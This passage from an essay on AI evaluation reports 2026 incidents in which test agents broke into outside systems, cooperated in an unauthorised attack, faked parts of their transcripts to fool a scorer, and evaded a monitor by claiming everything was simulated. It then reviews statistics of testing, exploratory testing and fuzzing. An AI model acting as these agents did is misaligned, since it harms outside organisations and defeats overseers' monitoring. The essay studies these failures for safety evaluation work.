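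This creates a dilemma for evaluators, because good elicitation requires difficult tasks, long time limits and few restrictions. If OpenAI had given its agents two hours and kept the filters on, the break-in would have been much less likely, but the company would also have learned less about what its models could do. Better isolation would reduce the danger to outsiders without weakening the test in the same way, though realistic tests sometimes need an internet connection.

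### Reading what the score leaves out

Security tools caught some of this behaviour because agents scanned a network, crashed a server or sent data through Tor. Anthropic's models set off no alarms, and people discovered their attacks only when they went back to the transcripts.

Reading transcripts is hard. METR's investigators had about 1,300, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. In six days at OpenAI's offices, they used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mainly to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read for them. Sol made errors that took time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

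In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked part of the record, so that a harmless-looking command appeared in place of the one that had actually run. The fakes METR found were small experiments, and more skilful ones would be harder to find. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers.

Anthropic also tested whether an existing monitor would have caught its incidents. The monitor, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed this written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But it caught the internal research model's incident only because that model wrote about the harm it had done.

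Both companies now scan transcripts routinely. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded and improved the monitoring after learning what to look for. The responders in June had also traced the activity to the right test but let it continue.

Outside investigators can help, although METR's inquiry had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to look at more data.

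METR also checked its own evaluations, and reported in an August update on its security that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking external organisations during them (METR, 2026).

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, and say that they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

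But the companies were looking for this kind of ability. They test their models' cryptographic skills before release, partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to respond. Anthropic's researchers had been working on the subject for months. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how they used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

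The December finding came from planned testing for a known danger, and only the particular weaknesses were a surprise. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so it isn't public whether the models were working through a fixed set of problems or helping researchers with a more open investigation.

Either way, a test containing only solved problems couldn't have produced the discovery. An evaluator can name the harm in advance and still leave the result open by asking a model to attack an algorithm that nobody has broken. A discovery like this is also easier to recognise than a message board on a package server, because the evaluators already know what a successful attack would mean.

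### Did targeted testing fail or succeed?

One reading of the summer's incidents is that targeted tests miss the abilities that matter. ExploitGym tests each agent separately, as a hacker with a single program to attack, so it couldn't measure what hundreds of agents could do together, which turned out to be the more alarming ability. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably couldn't have managed alone, partly because some agents were willing to ruin their own chances of passing to get information for the others. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

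Exploratory testing didn't predict the incidents either. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing, which normally includes automated exploration with Petri, gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe in Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting boundaries. The version without that training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now thinks that leaving out the extra training was a mistake.

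The other reading is that the surprises surfaced in targeted tests because those tests gave agents a hard goal, working tools and many hours, which few exploratory exercises do. Automated searches for unknown behaviour have mostly relied on short conversations or simulated tools. AISI makes a similar argument when it says the conduct it found is precisely what it exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation, before more capable models come into wide use.

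Calling these tests "controlled" is generous, because the agents were on the live internet and AISI itself says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. The findings also came from a Tor alert, a search through old transcripts and a break-in at another company, so it is hard to credit them to the design of the tests. The tests did contribute a demanding, realistic task. An explorer who set such a task without scoring it and read what the agent did might have found the same behaviour. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on this point.

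The incidents may also give a skewed picture of where models behave unexpectedly. All of them occurred in cybersecurity tests, where testers ask models to attack things and a wrong move can set off a security alarm. Equally unexpected behaviour in a biology test might leave no trace on a network. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is somewhat reassuring because it covered many tests outside cybersecurity, but its first stage searched for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a dangerous idea that a model wrote down and never acted on.

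## What a search that finds nothing can show

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts turned up no further break-ins of similar severity. Developers report many results of this kind, such as a hacking test that the model failed or a week of red teaming without a serious finding. Such a result is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any danger that existed. For simple searches, testers can calculate that likelihood.

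### Two sampling plans

Think of each test as one input from the huge set of things someone could ask a model to do, and suppose that a share θ of those inputs would reveal a dangerous ability. If testers draw n inputs at random, the chance that at least one reveals it is:

1 − (1 − θ)^n

Here (1 − θ)^n is the chance that every test misses. Testers can instead divide the inputs into regions and decide how many tests to run in each. If they run nᵢ tests in region i, where a share θᵢ of inputs reveals the danger, their chance of finding it is:

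1 − Π(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

The symbol Π means multiplying together the terms for all the regions.

Threat-model-driven assessment resembles the second plan, with the tests concentrated in regions specified in a threat model. Random drawing is only a rough model of exploration, because a skilled explorer who follows up odd answers should do better than chance, and a crowd that keeps reusing one template may do worse.

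Suppose the possible inputs are divided into ten regions of equal size, and threat models cover two of them, say cyberattack and biology. Testers can run 100 tests. The danger shows up in 2% of all inputs, all in one region, so 20% of the inputs in that region reveal it. A team that runs 50 tests in each covered region is almost certain to find the danger if it lies in one of them, since 1 − 0.8^50 is more than 99.99%, but cannot find it in the other eight. A team that draws all 100 inputs at random from the ten regions has an 87% chance of finding the danger, whichever region it is in.

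Targeting is therefore better only if the chance of an unnamed danger is below about 13%, which requires a lot of confidence in the list of threat models.

The answer changes if failures are 100 times rarer. Targeted testing then finds a danger in a named region 9.5% of the time, and random testing finds one anywhere 2% of the time. Targeting is better unless the chance that the danger is outside the named regions is above about 79%. The threat models therefore only have to do better than picking two of the ten regions at random, which would include the right one 20% of the time.

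Testers can also split their budget, for example by running 80 tests in the named regions and drawing 20 at random from all inputs.

| Plan for 100 tests | 2% of inputs fail, named region | 2% fail, unnamed region | 0.02% fail, named region | 0.02% fail, unnamed region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in each named region | Over 99.99% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| All at random | 87% | 87% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 in each of the ten regions | 89% | 89% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
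| 40 in each named region, 20 at random | 99.99% | 33% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

When failures are common, 80 targeted tests find a named danger nearly as reliably as 100, so the 80/20 split loses almost nothing. The split beats pure targeting if the chance of an unnamed danger is more than about 1 in 4,500, and it beats random testing if that chance is below about 20%. Testers could improve it by drawing the 20 exploratory inputs only from the eight unnamed regions, which raises the chance of finding an unnamed danger from 33% to 40%.

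When failures are rare, the split loses about 1.5 percentage points in a named region to gain 0.4 in an unnamed one. It then beats pure targeting only if an unnamed danger is very likely. Setting aside some tests for exploration therefore makes the most sense once further targeted tests would add little.

These figures assume that every test uses the same resources and that testers recognise a danger when they see it. The second assumption makes exploration look more effective than it is, because someone has to notice that an unexpected answer matters, whereas a program can check whether a model has captured ExploitGym's secret string.

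### When dividing the search helps

Software testers, who call dividing the inputs *partition testing*, have argued about this choice for decades. *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) found partition testing only slightly better than random testing in simulations, though most testers had expected it to win easily because it uses what they know about the program. The simulated programs had 25 or 50 regions, and partition testing ran one test in each. A region had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. These conditions seem to favour partition testing, since a single test will usually expose a region that almost always fails, but 32 random tests would have matched 25 partition tests.

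Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result so counterintuitive that they varied the number of regions, the tests per region and the failure rates. Random testing was still at least 80% as effective as divided testing in all of these variations. The gap widened when they made the failure-prone regions harder to reach by chance. In one such simulation, divided testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%.

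Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into groups and tests each group, helps when testers concentrate on places where they expect failures. Covering every feature evenly, they found, does little to uncover more failures. They proposed "suspicion testing", which means running extra tests on suspect code, such as code that the least experienced programmer wrote or that makes a designer uneasy. Threat-model-driven assessment is similar, because evaluators choose what to test based on what someone has reason to worry about. Hamlet and Taylor also thought that partition testing was the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be too rare for anyone to discover before it is too late.

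*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) shows mathematically when division helps. Division works well if it produces a region dense with failures. If the failures lie in regions that get few tests, division can be many times weaker than random testing. It is never worse than random testing when the regions are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests, as in the third row of the table.

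*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews later proofs that extend this result to regions of different sizes. If testers know nothing about where the failures are, they can guarantee doing at least as well as random testing only by giving each region tests in proportion to its size. Threat-model-driven assessment deliberately concentrates tests in some regions instead. This gives up the guarantee, but it makes sense if the threat models contain real information about where the danger lies.

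Others think the early comparisons were unfair to division. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, shows that treating each region's failure rate as known in advance systematically favours random testing, and that division compares better when the rates are uncertain. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also rejects some of the earlier conclusions that division is inefficient.

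For AI models, the most important number is the probability that a danger lies outside the list, and no formula can calculate it. The incidents of July 2026 are hard to classify as inside or outside the list, because developers had listed cybersecurity but hadn't tested for a mass attack by cooperating agents.

### How much a clean run rules out

If n independent tests find no failure, testers can ask how high the failure rate could be without making that result very surprising. They set (1 − θ)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for θ:

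θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, testers who see no failures in 100 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists how many failure-free tests are needed for other limits: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Even a 0.1% failure rate could mean 1,000 failures in every million uses. Showing that a rate is very low soon takes an impractical number of tests. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that it takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One test without a failure in each of 100 regions gives high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25.

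*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a model that handles all of them safely probably fails on fewer than 0.57% of such requests. But a model that failed once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of a clean result, and a model that failed once in 10,000 would have a 95% chance.

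Kaur also defends benchmarks against people who dismiss them. A model that failed on 1% of requests would pass all 520 only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against harms that common.

The calculation requires independent tests, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. If the 520 prompts were in groups of 25 versions, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, they would provide only about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts.

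The problem is worse for exploration. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. The rule of three then gives no useful limit. How much a search that finds nothing can show depends on how often the same expert would succeed against a dangerous model and how often against an acceptable one.

In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A single campaign that distinguishes well between dangerous and acceptable models can thus provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts.

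To estimate the first of these rates, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model that they know has the ability. They can often arrange this for a named ability, but not for one that nobody has thought of. The nearest substitute is a model with a planted behaviour. Anthropic's exploring agent found seven out of ten planted behaviours, so if it found nothing in a new model, the odds that the model has a similar behaviour would fall by a factor of about three at most. An ability that developed by accident could be harder to find than a planted one.

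Readers of safety reports usually can't do these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine developer documents and found only one measure of harm reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't explain its rounding.

### Estimating what hasn't turned up yet

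Exploration usually finds something, and testers then want to know how much is left. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and try to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. Its central idea is that the rarest kinds of finding are the best evidence about the kinds still missing.

The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next test will show something new:

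f₁/n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once. If each test shows one kind, a test picked at random from the record has an f₁/n chance of showing a kind found in no other test. The next test should have about the same chance of showing a new kind.

The *Chao1 estimate* gives the number of kinds still unseen, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice:

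((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Suppose red teamers hold 200 sessions with a model and find 30 kinds of problem, 12 of them once and 6 twice. The chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen kinds is 0.995 × 144/12, or about 12, so the team has found roughly 30 of 42.

Böhme tried these estimates on a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After 12 hours and 64 million inputs to an image-processing library, the fuzzer had found 447 paths through the code exactly once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and the Chao1 estimate was that the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach. After a day, the chance of a new path was below 1 in a million, and the estimated share of paths found was about 98%.

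The fuzzer hadn't caused any crashes. Böhme counted a crash as a new kind of result, so the estimated chance that the next input would produce something new was also an upper limit on the chance that it would cause a crash. That estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate.

Automated Capability Discovery was much further from running out of discoveries, because about 20% of its proposals still counted as new at the end of its main run.

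Small samples make these estimates unreliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any mix of kinds. With 200 sessions and 95% confidence, the guarantee is only that the true chance is within about 36 percentage points of the estimate, so the true chance behind the red team's 6% could be as high as 42%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 10,000 sessions. The usual error is probably much smaller, but a developer who needs a guarantee can't rely on that.

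The estimates also depend on what counts as a separate kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with outputs that differ only in wording. Suppose a reviewer decides that four of the red team's 12 one-off findings are the same flaw in different words. Although the model hasn't changed, the estimated chance of something new falls from 6% to 4%, and the estimated number of unseen kinds falls from 12 to about 5.

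Testers who keep checking the estimate and stop when it looks low enough also risk stopping after a lucky run of sessions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a chosen limit. The gambler loses money when a session reveals a new kind of failure and gains a little when it doesn't. Once the original stake has grown twentyfold, testers can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the limit.

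Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which AI models had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed about 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When a cheaper AI judge did much of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the method needed 8,943 in total. A 10% chance is still high for a product with millions of users.

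### Why these figures mislead for AI models

The calculations apply to the inputs that testers sample, but users choose their own. Li and colleagues can correct for the difference if they know how much more or less common each type of task will be in real use. Nobody knows this about future attackers, who will also change their methods when one fails. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble what attackers write, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check them against.

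Explorers change their methods too. Böhme's fuzzer adapted to what it had already found, and in one case it covered 83% of the code's statements after 15 minutes, when the formula had predicted 72%. A red team that discovers a new technique could likewise find a burst of problems just after estimating that it was nearly finished.

The formulas also treat every kind of finding as equally important. The 6% chance of finding something new could refer to a new kind of rude joke or a new way to help someone make a weapon. If the red team counts only severe findings and has none, f₁ is zero, so the Good–Turing estimate is also zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives a more sensible ceiling of 1.5%, assuming that the 200 sessions were independent and resembled real use.

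Earlier results can become obsolete when developers retrain a model or users connect it to new tools. A thousand tests that found no dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 Turbo without Naptime's tools would have revealed little about what it could do with those tools.

If a model is sandbagging, clean results show only how it behaves in tests, no matter how many testers collect. Even for a model that isn't sandbagging, the formulas estimate how often something happens under given conditions, not whether it is possible.

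### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

When testers have already named a harm, they can learn more from a clean result by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. A request for instructions to make chlorine gas might get a refusal 9,999 times and a useful answer once. The paper calls the chance of the harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*.

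These small chances add up. If each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, 10,000 queries have a 63% chance of getting at least one, even though each query would probably look safe if tested once.

Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

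log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Extending the line to a larger n makes it possible to predict, from a test of only 900 queries, how dangerous the worst of, say, 90,000 will be.

They tested the method with requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using several Claude models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

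With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That is still far more informative than a report that none of the 900 queries worked. Most of the experiments tracked the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which can miss other useful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

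Other researchers have reduced the number of samples needed for each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and correct for the difference from the original. This method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no unsafe outputs would only show that the rate was probably below 0.6%.

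Jones and colleagues assume that real queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Their comparisons also cover only deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which builds on their method, warns that forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Exploration might find such inputs, which testers could then add to the test set before forecasting again.

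## What software testing, fuzzing and drug safety have learned

Software engineers have run experiments to see whether testers who improvise find more bugs than testers who follow a plan, a question a formula can't answer. They have also spent decades feeding programs random input to see what breaks. Drug regulators require a short list of safety tests before anyone takes a new medicine, then collect reports of every kind of side effect once it is on sale.

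### Testing software with and without a script

A *test case* is a written description of what to type into a program and what should happen. In test-case-based testing, testers write the cases first and then run them. In *exploratory testing*, a tester learns how the program behaves while inventing and running tests, so each result influences the next test.

For a long time the evidence for exploratory testing was mostly anecdotal. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes a case in which 14 testers, most of them ordinary users with two days' training, spent two days testing a web publishing system that was about to go live. They reported about 150 defects, which stopped the release, and the developers needed three months to fix the worst 65. None of the six early AI red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had a comparable effect.

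In 2007 Itkonen, Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published a controlled trial with 79 master's students in Helsinki. The students tested jEdit, a text editor, after the researchers added defects to its code. Each student spent one 90-minute session exploring one set of features, and another testing a different set with test cases they had written beforehand.

The students found an average of 7.04 defects when exploring and 6.37 with test cases. If the two approaches were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time, so the trial showed no clear difference. But the comparison left out the time students had spent writing the test cases, which was about seven hours each.

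Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, used the same editor and one of the same sets of features, with 25 added defects. They recruited 24 professionals from three companies and 46 students, and assigned half to each approach. Each participant had 90 minutes, including the time to write any test cases. Those doing exploratory testing found an average of 8.34 defects, and the others found 1.83.

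Between these two trials, Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the first one with 51 new students and no time limit.

| | 2007 trial | 2013 repeat | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring | 1.5 hours | 4.6 hours on average | 1.5 hours |
| Time spent running test cases | 1.5 hours | 5.4 hours on average | 1.5 hours, including writing them |
| Extra time spent writing test cases | About 7 hours | 14.1 hours on average | None |
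| Defects per tester, exploring | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per tester, with test cases | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |

The time spent writing test cases most likely explains the different results. In Itkonen and Mäntylä's 2013 repeat, students found 1.49 defects per hour when exploring. With test cases, they found 1.32 per hour if only the time spent running tests counts, which is too close to show a real difference. If writing time also counts, the rate with test cases falls to 0.33, and exploring is about 4.5 times as fast. In the trial by Afzal and colleagues, where writing time came out of the same 90 minutes, the ratio was about 4.6. The close match is partly luck, since the testers and features differed, but it suggests that exploring saves preparation time more than it improves the testing itself.

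In the 90-minute trial, explorers found 30 defects that required combining three or more inputs or conditions, while testers with test cases found two. Afzal and colleagues suggest that explorers may have covered more of the program, or that following a detailed plan may have narrowed the other testers' attention, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Exploring didn't produce more false alarms either. In both Helsinki trials, students filed significantly more invalid reports when they used test cases.

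In the 2013 repeat, students who spent longer running test cases tended to find more defects, but time spent exploring had almost no relation to the number found. Perhaps explorers quickly found what they were going to find, or perhaps the better testers finished sooner. As a group, the students found 46 different defects. They found 40 by exploring, including two that the test cases missed, and 44 with test cases, including six that exploring missed.

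DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a practitioner's review of the 2007 trial, criticizes it for serious problems and objects to the common habit of treating exploratory testing as a technique. Afzal and colleagues also call it an approach, within which testers can use many techniques. In all three trials, the exploratory testers had a *charter*, a page that listed the features to cover and suggested what to look for. The trials therefore compared detailed scripts with loose directions, and none included testing without any direction.

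#### When the tests share the program's mistakes

Planned tests have another weakness, which more preparation time doesn't fix. If the tests and the program are based on the same document, they can contain the same misunderstandings.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, while other agents wrote tests from the same manuals. The new version of `make`, which developers use to build software from source code, passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other real packages with it. Fixing the problems took about another week.

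In another of the programs, a file viewer called less, eleven options did nothing. They went undetected through four audits and a set of 1,221 tests, of which 1,217 passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

An AI developer can make the same mistake by using one threat model both to design a model's safeguards and to test them. One way to check for this is to try the model on real work, as the researchers did with `make`.

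#### What the trials suggest for AI evaluators

An outside evaluator who gets a few days with a new model is in much the same position as the testers who had 90 minutes for everything. Evaluators who start by writing a detailed test may have little time left to run it, so the trial results support exploring instead. A developer that will run the same test on every future model can spread the effort of writing it across those models, much as a software company reuses its test cases after each update. Afzal and colleagues accept that exploratory testing may be a poor choice when testers need to repeat a test exactly.

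The trials are weaker evidence about whether exploratory testers would notice a dangerous ability in an AI model. The testers had a user guide describing what each of the editor's features should do, and they knew from experience how a text editor behaves. An AI model has no manual that lists its abilities. The editor also stayed the same throughout the trials, whereas a developer may replace a model a few weeks after testers have learned how it behaves.

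Because the researchers had added many of the defects themselves, they could also tell what testers had missed. AI agents that do exploratory testing are now evaluated in a similar way. *GUITestScape* (2026) hides 508 preset defects in 61 Android apps and gives an agent tasks that lead towards them without revealing what is wrong. Researchers also plant behaviours in AI models to see what testers miss.

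### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program generated inputs and watching for crashes. It began during a thunderstorm, when one of the researchers behind *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) was working from home over a phone line and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise, but the researchers were surprised that it made standard programs crash.

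They wrote a program that produced random characters and fed them to 88 standard programs on several versions of the Unix operating system. Depending on the version, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs they tested crashed or hung (stopped responding). Some of these versions had gone through commercial product testing. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that had created one of the security holes used by the Internet worm, an early piece of self-spreading malware.

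Miller and colleagues needed no theory of what might be wrong with any of these programs. They counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct, so a simple script could identify the failures.

#### How a fuzzer learns where to look

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose a program crashes only when its input starts with the four characters "BUG!". A fuzzer that picks four random bytes has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing them.

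*Coverage-guided fuzzing* does much better by keeping track of which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. A special compiler adds small markers to the program, which record the branches that run. A branch is a point where the program goes one way or another depending on its input.
2. The testers supply a few starting inputs, called *seeds*.
3. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random, for instance by altering a byte or deleting a chunk.
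4. It runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.
5. If the input reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise the fuzzer throws the input away.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 3, often millions of times.

If the program checks the four characters one at a time, an input starting with "B" reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. It then needs only a few thousand attempts to find all four. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes this feedback as letting the fuzzer gradually reach deeper into the code.

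Many errors don't crash a program straight away, so a fuzzer can miss them. Testers therefore add *sanitizers*, extra checks that report an error when, for example, the program reads memory it shouldn't.

Blind fuzzing can find crashes that coverage-guided fuzzing misses. Shafique and colleagues used both methods on their ten AI-written programs and the human-written originals, and found 24 distinct failures, 19 of them in the human-written versions. Seven crashes appeared only in the blind tests. The guided fuzzer missed four of these, and the other three were in the program `less`, for which the study has no coverage-guided results.

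A lack of crashes can also make a program look better than it is. The human-written version of dash, a command shell, crashed on a strange nested command. The AI-written version didn't crash because it didn't support that kind of command and reported an error instead.

#### Fuzzing at Google's scale

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz important open-source software continuously. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that after five months it was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. By May 2025, according to the project's page, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

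Finding so many flaws creates work for the volunteers who maintain the software. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) describe how Google now also uses AI to write patches. The flaws that AI red teams find are harder to fix, because retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour can change others.

Even 10 trillion inputs a day can leave large areas of code untested. A fuzzer reaches a program through a *fuzz target*, a short piece of code that passes inputs to one part of the software, and it can't find flaws in parts that no target reaches. In 2024 Google used AI-written targets to find a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google thought the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it (The Hacker News, 2024). FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports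 another OpenSSL flaw, 25 years old, that was found when researchers repaired a broken target.

Running a line of code doesn't show that it is correct, because it can work for most inputs and fail for one. Similarly, an AI exploration can miss a dangerous chemistry capability even if it includes a few hundred chemistry questions generated by an auditor model.

#### Each new flaw costs more than the last

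Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked what testers gain by adding computers. They analysed more than four years' worth of processor time, spent on nearly 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws again. But finding more flaws in the same amount of time was far more expensive. Roughly:

extra flaws found ≈ c × log₂(m)

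Here m is how many times more machines the testers use, and c is a constant that depends on the programs and the time limit. If c is 1, testers find one more flaw each time they double the number of machines, so finding five more takes 32 times as many machines and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many.

This happens because a fuzzer finds the easy flaws first. Suppose one flaw shows up once in a million inputs, another once in two million, and a third once in four million. After finding the first, the fuzzer must roughly double its total number of inputs to find the second, then double it again to find the third.

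The formula fitted the data closely, but Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the clock on ordinary fuzzing runs, as though the same work had happened faster. This assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly, so real fuzzing would require more machines. Their direct evidence on vulnerabilities came from 25 programs and simulated increases of up to 256 times. The pattern is less certain to continue for a company with 25,000 machines, an example they discuss.

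If AI exploration follows a similar pattern, a developer that doubles its budget for automated probing each year should expect a small, steady number of new findings each year, not twice as many. An attacker with 100 times the developer's resources would also find only somewhat more new flaws. This is moderately good news for defenders, provided they fix what they find, because attackers can easily rediscover known flaws.

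But the law describes a searcher that stays the same. Running the old targets on more machines would never have found the 2024 OpenSSL flaw, which shows how much a different searcher can matter. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes fuzzing's main limitation as adapting to feedback without understanding what the program means. An AI auditor has some of that understanding, so changing the auditor, its tools or its instructions may achieve more than running the same search for longer, as happened when Claude replaced GPT-4o as the auditor in Automated Capability Discovery.

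#### A crash is a ready-made alarm

Fuzzing works at such a scale because a computer can detect a crash with almost no computation, and nobody has to judge whether the crash is bad. Few harms from AI models give such a clear signal. A model that explains how to make a virus more contagious produces ordinary text, and the software running the model carries on as normal.

Testing a model costs far more per test than fuzzing software. Each round of Automated Capability Discovery cost about 9 cents, including the model that judged the answers. At that price, running as many rounds as OSS-Fuzz ran tests in one day in 2017 would cost about $900 billion. Models of a given ability have become cheaper, but not by nearly enough to match the cost of fuzzing.

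Errors in judging add up too. If a judge model wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, a search of 10 million transcripts would produce 10,000 false alarms for people to read. Fuzzers have a mild form of this problem. Shafique and colleagues had to replay apparent hangs by hand because some programs were only waiting for more input. One calculator that seemed frozen was computing a number with hundreds of thousands of digits.

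Some AI harms have an alarm, such as ExploitGym's secret string, and fuzzing is a good model for those. Evaluators can also build alarms, much as software testers add sanitizers. For example, they might leave a fake password where an agent has no reason to look and set up an alert for its use. This can catch an agent that breaks into systems, but not one that gives dangerous advice.

Fuzzing also benefits from repeatable failures. A saved input will usually crash the same version of a program again, so a developer can find the faulty line, fix it and check that the crash has gone. An AI model may give a different answer to the same input, and it has no single faulty line to fix.

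### Drug safety

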